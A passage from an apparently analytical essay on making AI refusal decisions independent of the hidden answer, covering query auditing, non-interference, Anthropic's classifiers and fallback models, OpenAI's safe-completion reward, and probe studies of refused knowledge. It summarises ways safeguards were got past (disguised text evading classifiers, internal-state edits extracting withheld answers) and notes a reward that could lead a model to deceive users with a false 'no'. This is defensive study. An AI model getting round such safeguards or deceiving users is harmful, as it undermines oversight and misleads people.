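In the example of P and Q, the decision about the second question depends on the hidden answer to the first. This is allowed because the asker has already seen that answer. In general, the rule may use the public record and the earlier questions, replies and refusals in her conversation. It may not use the operator's unpublished test results, reasoning the model did not show her, or the verdict on a draft reply that the system withheld.

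The problem is harder when someone asks about P from one account and about Q from another, because an operator who keeps a separate history for each conversation will not notice. *Enhancing cooperativity in controlled query evaluation over ontologies* (Bonatti, Cima and colleagues, 2025), which covers systems that protect secrets in structured collections of facts, treats several users as one user who asks all of their questions. Treating users this way in a public chat service would create a new leak, because a user who got a refusal about Q could infer that someone else had asked about P and been told "yes". The alternative is to refuse questions about P and Q from the start, which would also block their innocent uses.

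Bonatti and colleagues record the user's questions so that their system can answer more of them. Without a record, a system has to allow for every question the user might already have asked. Their system answers truthfully for as long as it can, partly because they assume that people ask their most important questions first. A patient attacker can exploit this by choosing the order of her questions, but she still can't learn anything the policy was meant to protect.

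The timing of a rule change can also reveal information. The *Glomarization FAQ* points out that if a man always says "no" and then starts refusing to answer, the police know that he has just done something. An operator who adds a question class the week after a successful experiment makes the same mistake. It would be safer to fix the classes before running the experiment, or to change them only in response to public events. The FAQ's writer later added that he sometimes forgets the policy and has to say mid-conversation that he should have been refusing all along. A model could do this too, but only if the question prompts it to apply the policy. If it applies the policy only when the true answer turns out to be dangerous, the switch to refusing reveals the answer.

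Biskup and Weibert report that censors have to be more restrictive when the user knows the list of secrets, so keeping the rule secret might allow fewer refusals. Bonatti and colleagues nevertheless assume that an attacker knows the secrets to be protected and the algorithm that protects them, because the attacker may be an insider or even the system's designer. This is in line with Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography. The assumption seems at least as appropriate for a chat assistant, since anyone can learn a lot about its rule by asking many questions and noting which ones it refuses.

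### Keeping refusals few

Database researchers have had some success in reducing refusals. In *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing*, Nabar, Marthi and colleagues (2006) developed efficient auditors for questions about maxima, or about a mix of maxima and minima. They also analysed how denying questions affects an auditor's usefulness, and found that for sums over a large database, an auditor can work with few denials. This is probably because each sum mixes many people's values, so a modest number of sums will rarely combine to isolate one person.

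Another approach is to let denials reveal information and keep a record of it, which a simulatable auditor does not need to do. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* describes how to work out everything a denial reveals and include it when auditing later questions. Each denial requires solving an optimisation problem, and the whole audit is a series of convex optimisation problems, which computers can generally solve efficiently.

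Neither method transfers directly to free text. The optimisation needs an exact mathematical description of what each reply implies about the data, and nobody has one for a paragraph of English.

The result about large databases also depends on what people ask. It is encouraging if most people ask for broad totals, but someone who wants to know about method M will ask about M. A question about one method is like a sum over one person, which the auditor would have to deny however large the database was. Designers can still use the general lesson that broad questions are usually safer than narrow ones. For example, it may be fine to answer "What fraction of known methods produce H?" even if the policy refuses every question about a particular method.

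### The wording of the refusal

The wording of a refusal can also leak the answer. For example, a model that writes each refusal afresh might write a longer message or add a safety warning when the method a user asks about really is dangerous. The safest choice is one fixed message for the whole class of questions, such as "I don't answer questions of this kind, whatever the answer is." The *Glomarization FAQ* notes that its writer sometimes says "that's classified" instead of his usual formula because it sounds cooler. This does no harm as long as his choice doesn't depend on the true answer.

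A refusal message can give a reason if the asker could have predicted that reason from her question. For example, "I don't discuss whether methods in family F produce H" identifies the class of questions being refused, so she doesn't have to guess. But "I can't help because this method is dangerous" reveals the answer. A vague reason also reveals the answer if the model gives it for only some of the possible answers.

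The message also shouldn't claim that the model doesn't know the answer when it does. Besides being false, this would make the model's honest statements of ignorance less believable. But a system that refuses only when it has an answer reveals that it has one. Biskup and Weibert, who study databases with missing entries, show that even knowing this can expose a secret. Their censor therefore sometimes refuses when it could truthfully say "I don't know". In three entries of its decision table, the censor refuses only to protect other refusals, and Biskup and Weibert prove that a secure censor needs all three under their assumptions.

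An operator could avoid refusals by having the model lie, which the asker may not notice. But Biskup and Weibert point out that users of a system that only refuses can rely on every answer they do get, which matters in a hospital where doctors use the answers to choose medication. Lies also have to stay consistent with the system's other answers. Suppose a database falsely denies that a patient has cancer, and truthfully says that she does not have AIDS or influenza. If it then confirms that she has one of the three, the asker can tell that it has lied. To prevent this, a lying system has to protect every statement of the form "one of these secrets is true" as well as the individual secrets.

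The *Glomarization FAQ* explains that its writer refuses instead of lying because he wants people to be able to trust his promises. Yudkowsky agrees up to a point, but would lie to Nazis who asked whether he had Jews in the attic, since a refusal there would be disastrous. His proposed standard, meta-honesty, is to lie only where an unusually honest person would, and to be completely honest when someone asks in which hypothetical situations he would lie. An operator would struggle to justify lies about hazardous methods on these grounds, because Yudkowsky's exception covers cases where the asker doesn't expect a refusal and refusing would reveal the secret. Users of chat assistants do expect refusals, and a refusal that doesn't depend on the answer reveals nothing about it.

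Yudkowsky cites seven experiments with 3,883 participants on lies meant to help the listener. Speakers often thought leaving something out was more ethical than telling such a lie, while listeners often thought the opposite. The experiments don't cover lies that protect third parties, the relevant case for most hazardous questions, but they suggest that a user may not feel well treated just because the system didn't lie to her.

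A user who is refused may feel better about it if she can find out how the policy works. If she asks "would you still refuse if M were harmless?", a model with an answer-independent policy can truthfully say yes. A model with an answer-dependent policy would have to either lie or say no, which would reveal that M is dangerous. Yudkowsky warns that questions about someone's honesty policy shouldn't probe the facts that the policy protects, and the same limit applies here. The model can explain which classes of questions it refuses and how the operator chose them from public information. But it should also refuse to answer "Did the operator have M in mind when it chose this class?", because the answer could reveal whether M is dangerous.

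## Placing the decision where the answer cannot influence it

A public rule and a fixed message protect an answer only if the part of the system that applies the rule doesn't have the answer. In a chat service, several parts could apply the rule. An input classifier is a separate model that judges a request before the main model produces any output. An output classifier judges the main model's response as it is written or afterwards. The main model can also decide whether to refuse.

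### Non-interference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, describe a system that several groups of people share. One group does not interfere with another if nothing it does affects what the other group sees. To check this, take a record of everything the users did, delete the first group's commands, and run the rest. If w is the record, G is the first group and u is anyone in the second group, the condition is

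output to u after w = output to u after w without G's commands,

and it must hold for every possible record.

In one of their examples, the commands for creating, changing and deleting a file do not interfere with a certain user, and the file did not exist at the start. The system must then always report to her that the file doesn't exist, even after somebody has created it. A system can therefore meet the condition by giving false information, but a refusal that never varies would also meet it without doing so.

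For a refusal policy, the commands to delete are all the steps that brought the hidden answer into the system. In the earlier blocklist example, deleting the operator's private tests would leave the list empty, and the system would answer the question about method 17, so the tests interfere with what the asker sees. If the operator instead refuses every question about family F because of a published report, deleting the tests does not change what the asker sees. Goguen and Meseguer say that their approach also covers partly or entirely manual systems, so it applies to the operator's staff as well as the software.

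The definition has two limits that matter here. Goguen and Meseguer exclude secrets that someone can infer from information she is allowed to have, so non-interference would not stop the asker who learns separately that M has property P and property Q. Ryan and Schneider point out in *Process Algebra and Non-interference* that the definition is also problematic for systems that don't always respond in the same way, and researchers have proposed many refinements. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question may get a refusal once and a reply the next time. The natural version for them compares probabilities, which gives the earlier equation for answer-independence.

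### Five places for the decision

| Where the decision happens | What it can draw on | What a refusal can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier that reads only the question | The question and earlier exchanges | Nothing about the answer, unless the classifier learned it in training |
| Classifier that also reads private context | The above, plus files, stored memory, search results or the operator's instructions | Whether the private text contains something the rule covers |
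| Output classifier | The response, often together with the question | Whether the response was dangerous, and so often the answer itself |
| The answering model | Everything in the conversation and everything it learned in training | The answer, or the fact that the model has one |
| Training that judges the response | The question and a finished response, during training | Which answers or details the training penalised |

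The asker could take a file she uploaded into account when predicting a refusal, because the file is part of the history. But suppose a company's assistant can read laboratory records that she hasn't read. If she asks for a project summary and a biology check blocks the request, she can infer that the records contain something the biology rule covers.

Output classifiers are the clearest case of answer-dependent refusal, but developers use them because they catch attacks that input classifiers miss. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested an Anthropic system with separate classifiers for requests and responses. Attackers got past it by disguising the text so that each side looked harmless by itself. The researchers then tried a single classifier that reads the response together with the request. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts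 on the old system and 2 in 226,000 on the new one, less than half the rate. Reading both sides should help against such disguises, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the second count is only two.

Cunningham and colleagues also trained a classifier to flag an exchange only once harmful content appeared. If two exchanges began identically, it was supposed to flag only the one that became harmful. This avoids needless refusals, but it is the opposite of what a simulatable auditor does, because the flag depends on what the model went on to write, which the asker could not have known from her question.

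A designer might combine the two approaches by refusing a broad class of questions at the start and keeping an output classifier as a backup. In the earlier example, 100 of the 2,000 candidate methods are dangerous. Suppose the input check refuses half of the questions without regard to the answer, and the output check then blocks 90% of the remaining dangerous answers and 2% of the harmless ones.

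| Outcome | Dangerous | Harmless | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused before any output | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Blocked during the reply | 45 | 19 | 70% |
| Answered | 5 | 931 | 0.5% |

The early refusals reveal nothing, but a block during the reply raises the probability of danger from 5% to 70%. If the two kinds of refusal looked identical, the probability after either would be about 9%. Making them identical helps only if the asker cannot predict the input check. If its rule is public and doesn't cover her question, she can tell that a refusal came from the output check, even if the messages are identical. It is better to have the input check cover most of the dangerous questions, so that the output check rarely has anything to block.

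### Anthropic's checks on Fable 5 and Opus 5

Anthropic's 2026 models are a useful example because the company has documented their safeguards in some detail. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights (learned parameters). Only vetted partners can use Mythos 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation (attempts to extract the model's abilities or reasoning). Anthropic describes the classifiers as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from responding.

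The classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including stored memory, files, web search results and material from connected services. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, content the user didn't type can therefore trigger a block. A block can come before the reply starts or partway through it.

In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request usually falls back to a less capable model, and the user sees a notice naming the model that answered. Fable 5 currently falls back to Opus 5 for biology and chemistry and to Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. Whether Opus 5 falls back depends on the subject, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains. Some cybersecurity requests fall back to Opus 4.8, but biology requests do not fall back, because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable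 than Fable 5 at long research tasks. The newer Opus 5.5 does fall back for biology. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 both block attempts to extract their internal reasoning, with no fallback.

A block could be independent of the answer if it comes before any output and depends only on the topic of the user's question. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing company Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions soon after launch. At that rate, refusals can vary little with the answer. The article also says that flagged prompts never reached Fable 5, but that can't be true of every block, because some come partway through a reply.

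Blocks partway through a response are answer-dependent whenever the classifier reacts to what the model has written. Blocks triggered by files or search results may be independent of the answer to the question, but they can reveal something about text the user hasn't seen. Anthropic also says it is adding account trust signals to the Opus safeguards. A user can't reproduce a decision that depends on a trust rating she can't see, so it isn't simulatable. It can still be answer-independent, because her rating doesn't indicate whether M produces H.

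Developers who connect their own software to the models learn more about a refusal than ordinary users do. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that a refusal normally names the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio", and gives a short explanation. The policy area is most revealing when a seemingly unrelated question gets a biology refusal, because something in the context or the response must have triggered it.

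The developer can also tell whether a block came early or late in a reply. When a reply arrives all at once and a classifier stops it partway, the service discards the unfinished text and the fallback model starts again, but the usage record still shows how many tokens (pieces of words) the first model produced. After a fallback, the service may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. The developer learns nothing new from these later switches, since they depend only on a decision the developer has already seen.

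Anthropic's published reason for the safeguards is misuse of the models' capabilities, not simulatability. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Fable 5 could give a malicious user substantial help with a biological weapon, and that such users can disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. For frontier AI development, the system card says instead that Anthropic does not want to speed up other developers who may lack similar safeguards. Any independence between these checks and the hidden answer is therefore a side effect. That independence may weaken as Anthropic makes the classifiers more precise, as the company did for biology in August 2026, because a precise filter's refusals are more informative.

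### How an input classifier can contain the answer

An input classifier can be unsafe even if it reads only the question. If it has learned in training which methods are dangerous, it can refuse questions about those methods and allow questions about the others. It is then a blocklist whose entries nobody can find by reading the code.

This knowledge can enter the classifier through its training examples. Suppose an operator labels a thousand questions of the form "does this method produce H?" and marks only the ones where the answer is yes. The questions differ only in the name of the method, so the classifier can match the labels only by learning which names go with "yes".

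Anthropic's approach seems less exposed to this because it starts with written rules about subjects. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making certain legally controlled chemicals. Staff then generate training examples from the rules. Since the list of controlled chemicals is public, a refusal based on it reveals nothing new. But exceptions can also leak information. If an expert exempts a method because an unpublished test found it harmless, the exemption reveals the test's result.

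A classifier may also have the knowledge before this training starts. Cunningham and colleagues built theirs from Claude Haiku models, general language models that have learned a good deal of science. Training such a classifier to detect "harmful" requests may encourage it to work out the answer to the user's question, if it can. Using a smaller model reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

The third way is to use the numbers that the main model computes as it processes text. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues recommend for commercial use, the first check is a linear probe, which applies a simple formula to these numbers. The probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier, and the final score combines the outputs of the probe and the classifier. Anthropic explains that the model's internal numbers can indicate that a request seems harmful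 even before the model has formulated a response. A probe can therefore stop a request before the first word of a reply and still depend on information the model has learned. Anthropic calls Fable 5's classifiers an extension of its earlier work, so they may include a similar probe.

The timing of a block is not a reliable guide to what the block depends on. Goguen and Meseguer's deletion test is more reliable. The operator would remove every unpublished result from the labels and rules, retrain the classifier, and check whether it still refuses the same questions. This would detect knowledge that came in through the labels, but not knowledge the underlying language model already had.

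To keep the answer from influencing the decision, a designer could replace the method's name with a placeholder before the classifier reads the question, and add only public facts, such as whether the method belongs to a particular family. The classifier would then have to treat all methods with the same public facts alike. However, the program inserting the placeholders has to recognise the names, and a user might describe a method without naming it.

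### Answering from a model that lacks the knowledge

An operator can also send the question to a model that doesn't have the answer. Suppose the main model has learned whether M produces H and a second model has not. The second model can reply "I don't know" or discuss the public literature on similar methods. Its reply cannot depend on a fact it doesn't have, so it meets the non-interference condition without a refusal rule of its own, and the user gets something more useful than a refusal.

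The decision to switch models still must not depend on the answer. If the main model hands over only the dangerous questions, a user learns as much from a notice that another model answered as from a refusal.

Anthropic's fallback partly follows this approach. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning capabilities to complete the high-risk requests that Fable 5 passes to it. Anthropic claims only that Opus 5 has less biological capability than Fable 5 and cannot help a malicious user as much.

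A model can lack the ability to carry out a long project and still know many individual facts. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when the fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered the questions Fable refused, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as wrong. Opus evidently got many of the refused questions right, which is good for ordinary users, and those questions were presumably harmless. But it suggests that fallback is a better safeguard against misuse in long, difficult projects than against revealing a yes-or-no fact, which both models may know. Opus also has its own safeguards, so it may refuse too, and that refusal could depend on the answer.

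Fallback has another problem when a classifier blocks a reply partway through. If Fable 5 is sending the reply word by word, the service passes the unfinished text to the fallback model, which continues from there and so receives any information Fable 5 had already written. For a policy meant to hide an answer, it would be safer to discard the text and start again, as the service does when a reply arrives all at once.

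### OpenAI's safe-completion training

OpenAI has made nearly the opposite choice. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to judge its own response more than the user's request. It had trained an earlier model, o3, to comply or refuse depending on the intent a request seemed to show.

Yuan and colleagues argue that this makes a model's behaviour brittle. In their example, the o3 model received two requests for the same technical details about equipment with both ordinary and dangerous uses. It fully answered the one with neutral wording and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. They add that refusing by subject forces a choice between blocking a whole field, such as virology, and allowing some dangerous answers.

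The first argument is a convincing objection to judging intent, but a weaker one to refusing a class of questions. A class defined by the information requested would include both versions of the question, so the system would refuse both. The second argument applies to any class-based policy, since the system would also refuse harmless questions in the class.

The new training has two stages. In the first, a model reads the written policy for the relevant subject and produces example responses, which OpenAI uses to train the final model. The examples teach it to choose between a direct answer, a safe completion, which gives general information without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In the second stage, automated graders score the model's responses, and the training increases the reward

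r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, each between 0 and 1. A severe violation has s = 0, so it earns nothing however helpful it is. A response also counts as helpful if it offers a good alternative instead of doing what the user asked. The policy behind s asks whether a response would make a harmful act materially easier. If the user states a clear intention to do harm, the model should still refuse, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

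Yuan and colleagues measured the effect by comparing two pairs of models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each. The models in one pair differed only in their safety training. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differed in design, training data and general ability. An automated grader rated GPT-5 Thinking safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses, and by 10 points on malicious prompts.

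The controlled pair is better evidence about the training method, and its results were more modest. Safety improved on dual-use prompts and stayed about the same on benign and malicious ones. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. However, a plain refusal gets the lowest score on that scale, so replacing refusals with safety information would raise the average almost automatically.

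Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Their results were similar:

| Comparison | Share rated safe | Share judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Controlled pair, safe completion | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o3 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.90 | 0.56 |

The unsafe responses also tended to be less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

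These are good results if the aim is to limit the harm in each response, but Yuan and colleagues did not measure what a change in response reveals. Their reward could make the problem worse for a yes-or-no question. Suppose that the policy treats a true "yes" to "does M produce H?" as a severe violation and a true "no" as harmless, and that general information about such methods has a helpfulness of 0.5.

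| Response | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true "no" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A true "yes" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| General information | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The model gets the most reward for saying "no" if M is harmless and for giving general information if M is dangerous. A model that learned this perfectly would give general information only when the answer was "yes", so a reply that looks harmless would reveal the answer. If the helpfulness grader couldn't check the facts, a false "no" might get even more reward, and the model would then hide the answer by deceiving the user.

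A designer could keep the hidden answer from influencing the decision by giving "yes" and "no" the same low safety score for every question in a protected class. General information would then receive the highest reward whichever answer was true. But the grader would need to recognise the class from the question, which brings back part of the judging of requests that the method was meant to replace.

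OpenAI has used a filter in addition to response training. Cunningham and colleagues quote a 2025 OpenAI description of the filter, in which the first tier is a fast classifier that decides whether content relates to biology. A topic check like this could be independent of the answer, but it only decides which content gets a closer check that uses more compute. If the closer check reads the response, the final decision can still depend on the answer.

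### Partial answers and omissions

A partial answer can reveal more than a refusal, because there are many ways to leave something out. Suppose a procedure has ten steps and the model describes seven, omitting the three it considers dangerous. There are 120 ways to choose three steps out of ten, so the choice can convey up to 6.9 bits of information, whereas a plain refusal can convey at most one. An asker who had all ten steps from elsewhere would learn which three the model considers dangerous.

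A partial answer leaks much less if the model chooses what to omit based on the question rather than the hidden answer. For example, OpenAI's policy allows only broad overviews of commonly known methods when someone asks about criminal tactics. If a model leaves out every quantity from every procedure in a class, the asker could have predicted what would be missing. In Yuan and colleagues' GPT-5 example, the model declined to provide the specific figures the user had asked for and offered general guidance instead. The things it listed as missing came from the user's request, so the list revealed nothing new.

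Suggested alternatives can also leak the hidden answer. If a model recommends method N only when M is dangerous, the recommendation reveals that M is dangerous. It may also suggest that the model classifies N as harmless, which could help someone narrow down a list of methods. The model should therefore offer the same alternatives for every question in the class.

Most research on helpful refusals has a different goal. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a model's internal values while it writes, so that it refuses first, then gives an explanation and a safer alternative. Its "leakage rate" is the share of unsafe responses among those that offer an alternative. A response with no unsafe content could still reveal the answer if the model responds that way only when the answer is dangerous.

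Kwon and colleagues also criticize short, fixed refusals for giving users no explanation or help. But a fixed message doesn't have to be short. For each question class, a designer can write one that includes an explanation, general information and alternatives.

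## Whether a model that knows the answer can ignore it when refusing

A separate classifier might keep refusals independent of the answer because it doesn't know whether method M produces harmful result H. When the answering model itself decides whether to refuse, it may already know, and then it has to refuse in the same way whatever the answer is. People do this fairly often. For example, a doctor who never discusses her patients knows their diagnoses but gives the same reply about all of them. Language models might be able to do it too, but most of the relevant experiments measure what a model knows while it refuses, and few measure whether that knowledge changes the decision.

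### Having the answer and using it

Suppose a model's internal state consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the question belongs to a protected class, and the second is 1 if the true answer is dangerous. A model that refuses whenever the first number is 1 satisfies answer-independence because it doesn't use the second, even though anyone who could read its internal state would see the answer there. A model that refuses only when both numbers are 1 breaks answer-independence, because each refusal reveals that the answer is dangerous.

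Real models have thousands of internal numbers, and researchers usually look for an answer among them with a linear probe, a simple formula of the kind Anthropic uses to screen requests. They fit the probe on questions whose answers they know and test it on others. A successful probe would give the same result for both imaginary models, so an auditor can't use it to tell which one she has.

A probe needs a control even when it is used only to show that a model knows the answer. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, notes that a probe may succeed by picking up features of the question, such as a date, instead of anything the model knows. He therefore compared his probes with classifiers given only features of the question. For predicting whether the small model Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly, using its internal state improved on the best of these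 classifiers by at most about 3 percentage points, which was within the noise.

It is harder to measure whether a model uses the answer when deciding to refuse than whether it knows the answer, because most questions have only one true answer. A researcher can't keep the question "does M produce H?" fixed and change the fact in a trained model's memory. They can instead compare many similar questions with different answers, or give the model the answer in a private note and change the note.

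### Refusing under a blanket instruction

Liu and colleagues showed that a refusing model can still hold the correct answer. They used questions with two options, A and B. Each question came in two versions. One told the model to answer with A or B, and the other told it to withhold the answer for safety reasons and output a single fixed word.

The researchers' main model, Qwen2.5-7B, always obeyed the instruction to withhold the answer, but a linear probe fitted on three-quarters of the questions identified the correct option for all the rest. The researchers could also make models from several families give the answer by editing their internal state. This took a more limited edit than restoring the refusal.

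Liu and colleagues warn that a probe's success can overestimate "true behavioural control", since a model may not act on information that a probe can find. An auditor who finds the answer inside a refusing model has therefore not shown that the refusals leak it. She has found a different risk, that someone could extract the answer from the model's internals, which matters most for models that anyone can download and edit.

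The experiment also shows that a model can know an answer and still refuse to give it. If Qwen2.5-7B refused every question, its refusals could not reveal whether A or B was correct. But this was about the easiest case possible. The model had instructions to refuse, so it didn't have to judge which questions called for a refusal. Neither option was more dangerous than the other, so it also had no reason to treat them differently. A model trained to avoid harm might find it harder to refuse a question whose true answer is a harmless "no".

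A refusal rate below 100% leaves more room for the answer to leak. Llama-3.2-3B refused 83.2% of the time under the same kind of instruction. If A and B were correct equally often, the model might have refused 83.2% of the time whichever was correct, and its refusals would have revealed nothing about the answer. It could also have reached the same average by refusing every time A was correct and 66.4% of the time B was. In that case, a refusal would raise the probability of A from 50% to 60%, and any other response would show that the answer was B. Telling these cases apart requires separate refusal rates for the two answers. For a refusal policy, the rates that matter are those for dangerous and harmless answers.

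### Leaks outside the decision to refuse

When a model refuses uniformly, the answer may still influence something else. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) studied contested figures that models usually decline to give, such as a country's average IQ. They had no true values for these figures and were interested only in the models' answers. They got three small open models to give figures despite their refusals. Then they gave each model a bland sentence, "This document describes" followed by a name, and trained linear probes to predict those figures from the model's internal state.

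The correlation between the predicted and stated figures exceeded 0.8 for a country's average IQ. For occupations, most correlations were around 0.7 in Gemma 2 9B, the largest of the three models, and lower in the other two. The probes did worse with political figures and invented names. The bland sentence didn't mention IQ or any other refused attribute, so the models had formed these associations without being asked for them. Probes trained on a model before its instruction training, when it didn't yet refuse, sometimes also worked on it afterward. Refusal training therefore seems to leave much of the information in place.

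Shrivastava and Holtzman also asked the models to compare pairs, such as which of two countries had more of some attribute. They calculated a ranking from up to 15,000 choices per attribute and type of name. For two attributes of occupations, the ranking's correlation with the probe's predictions was above 0.7. They conclude that models actively use the refused information.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the models usually refused the comparisons too and the researchers had to get around those refusals. The result shows that two sets of normally withheld answers agree with each other, but not that a comparison the model is willing to make would reveal a refused figure. In the paper's example of such a leak, a user mentions his occupation and asks what to study, and the model suggests something easier because it associates his occupation with low intelligence.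 If this happened, the model could refuse every direct question about occupations and still reveal the association through its advice. Shrivastava and Holtzman leave tests of this kind to future work.

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model has a secret in its context, its harmless outputs carry some information about the secret even when it correctly refuses to reveal it. Routine tasks can also reveal facts from a user's stored memories. The effect resembles the one Holtzman and West found in short stories. Holtzman and West also describe a financial assistant whose instructions forbid it to mention that the company is low on capital. When asked for a report on something unrelated, it uses phrases such as "running out of money", which an attentive reader may notice.

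Sometimes the refusal message itself contains the secret. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) describes 895 trials with adversarial prompts and a protected value already in the model's context. The value appeared in 52 final answers, 27 of which were refusals that quoted it. An auditor who counted refusals would have recorded all 27 as successes. Most of the leaks came from a few of the nine set-ups, and three set-ups never leaked. A fixed refusal message would have prevented the 27 leaks in refusals but not the other 25, where the model complied.

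### "Don't know" and "won't say"

A model may refuse because it lacks the answer or because its safety rules forbid giving it. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the two refusals work the same way inside a model. The researchers wrote 213 sets of four closely matched questions. In each set, one question was unanswerable, such as a request for the phone number of someone who doesn't exist, and another used similar wording to ask about something real and sensitive. The other two were near copies of these that the model should answer. The researchers used three open models and a version of each that they had trained to make both kinds of refusal.

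For each of the two kinds of refusal, the researchers averaged the difference in internal state between the refused questions and their near copies. This average gives a direction, which is roughly how the model's state shifts when it is going to refuse. At the layer where the two directions were closest, their similarity ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 across the six models, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

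The directions were similar, but the two kinds of refusal were not interchangeable. A probe trained to recognise safety refusals was 80% to 86% accurate on "don't know" refusals, whereas one trained on "don't know" refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would score 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that a shared mechanism first triggers the refusal and the model's later layers determine the reason. The researchers kept a set only if all six models refused and answered as intended, so the 213 sets are all clear cases, and models may handle borderline questions differently.

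This overlap could be a problem for answer-independence because it could make safety refusals depend partly on what the model knows. If not knowing an answer and not being allowed to give it both make the same refusal more likely, a model might refuse a question that is only mildly sensitive when it is unsure of the answer and reply when it is confident. Son and colleagues didn't test for this, but they expect that training a model to refuse more in general may affect both kinds of refusal.

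Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions, and it refused 147 of them. All 147 were about events after the end of its training data, and nearly all questions about such events name a year. It refused none of the 153 obscure questions about earlier events, although it got about two-thirds of them wrong. Kazei concludes that a cue in the question, rather than uncertainty about the answer, triggers the refusals.

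This is a defect in a factual assistant, but a refusal policy needs something like it, because the person asking can also see the date. However, the date can't be the whole explanation, because the model attempted 341 of the 488 questions about later events. Predicting from the model's internal state whether it would refuse a question or answer it wrongly also worked about 7 percentage points better than predicting from the question's features. The extra information might be an internal estimate of whether the model can answer, or subtler features of the question's wording.

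### Honest ignorance and uniform refusal

Developers usually want a model's refusals on factual questions to depend on what it knows. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring this with the Refusal Index, the rank correlation between the probability that a model refuses a question and the probability that it would get the question wrong. A model with an index of 1 is always more likely to refuse whichever of two questions it is more likely to get wrong. To estimate the index, the researchers ask the model the questions once with refusals allowed, then ask the refused ones again and require an answer.

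None of the 16 models tested was close to ideal. Across five open models, the index averaged 0.48 for facts from Wikipedia, and 0.24 and 0.32 on two tests where the supplied text was contradictory or lacked the answer. Telling a model to be more cautious made it refuse more often but hardly changed its index.

Some developers also train for this. Kazei notes that Llama 3's training included a stage that produced refusals for questions the model had answered confidently but wrongly. Son and colleagues' method for "don't know" refusals has a similar aim.

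This kind of honesty doesn't have to conflict with answer-independence. The Refusal Index depends on whether the model knows the answer, while answer-independence concerns what the answer is. If a model were equally likely to know dangerous and harmless answers, an honest "I don't know" wouldn't reveal whether the answer is dangerous. In practice, whether a model knows an answer is probably related to whether that answer is dangerous. Scientists publish positive results more readily than negative ones, so a model is more likely to have read that a method produces H than that it doesn't.

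Suppose the model knows the answer for 80% of the dangerous methods and 20% of the harmless ones among the 2,000 candidates in the earlier example. It refuses whenever it knows the answer, whether "yes" or "no", and otherwise replies "I don't know".

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model knows, so it refuses | 80 | 380 | 17% |
| Model replies "I don't know" | 20 | 1,520 | 1.3% |
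| All candidates | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |

The model never considers whether the answer is "yes" or "no" when deciding whether to refuse. A refusal still more than triples the probability of danger, because the fact that the model has an answer is evidence of what that answer is.

The conflict mostly disappears if the system first checks whether the question belongs to a protected class. If it does, the system gives the fixed refusal whether or not the model knows the answer. Otherwise, the model answers if it can and says it doesn't know if it can't. In the example, every candidate would then get the same refusal, and the probability of danger would stay at 5%.

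A developer who adopts this order should measure the Refusal Index only on questions outside the protected classes. The refusal rate should be constant within those classes, so there is no ranking to correlate, and including those questions could make a correct policy look badly calibrated.

Models may not check a question's class before deciding whether to refuse unless they are made to. Son and colleagues describe models as committing to refuse first and producing the reason later, whereas a class check needs the reason first. They also found that training on "don't know" refusals before safety refusals worked better, since the reverse order substantially reduced the models' general ability. But the order of training doesn't determine the order in which a finished model works through a question. The most dependable way to make the class check come first is probably to have a separate classifier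 do it before the model starts.

### Reasoning before the decision

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they reply, so they can work out the answer before deciding whether to refuse. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025, revised 2026), Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi investigated when such models make that decision. They gave four open models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. For each request, each model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning, then five replies from each piece. An automated grader scored how far each reply complied.

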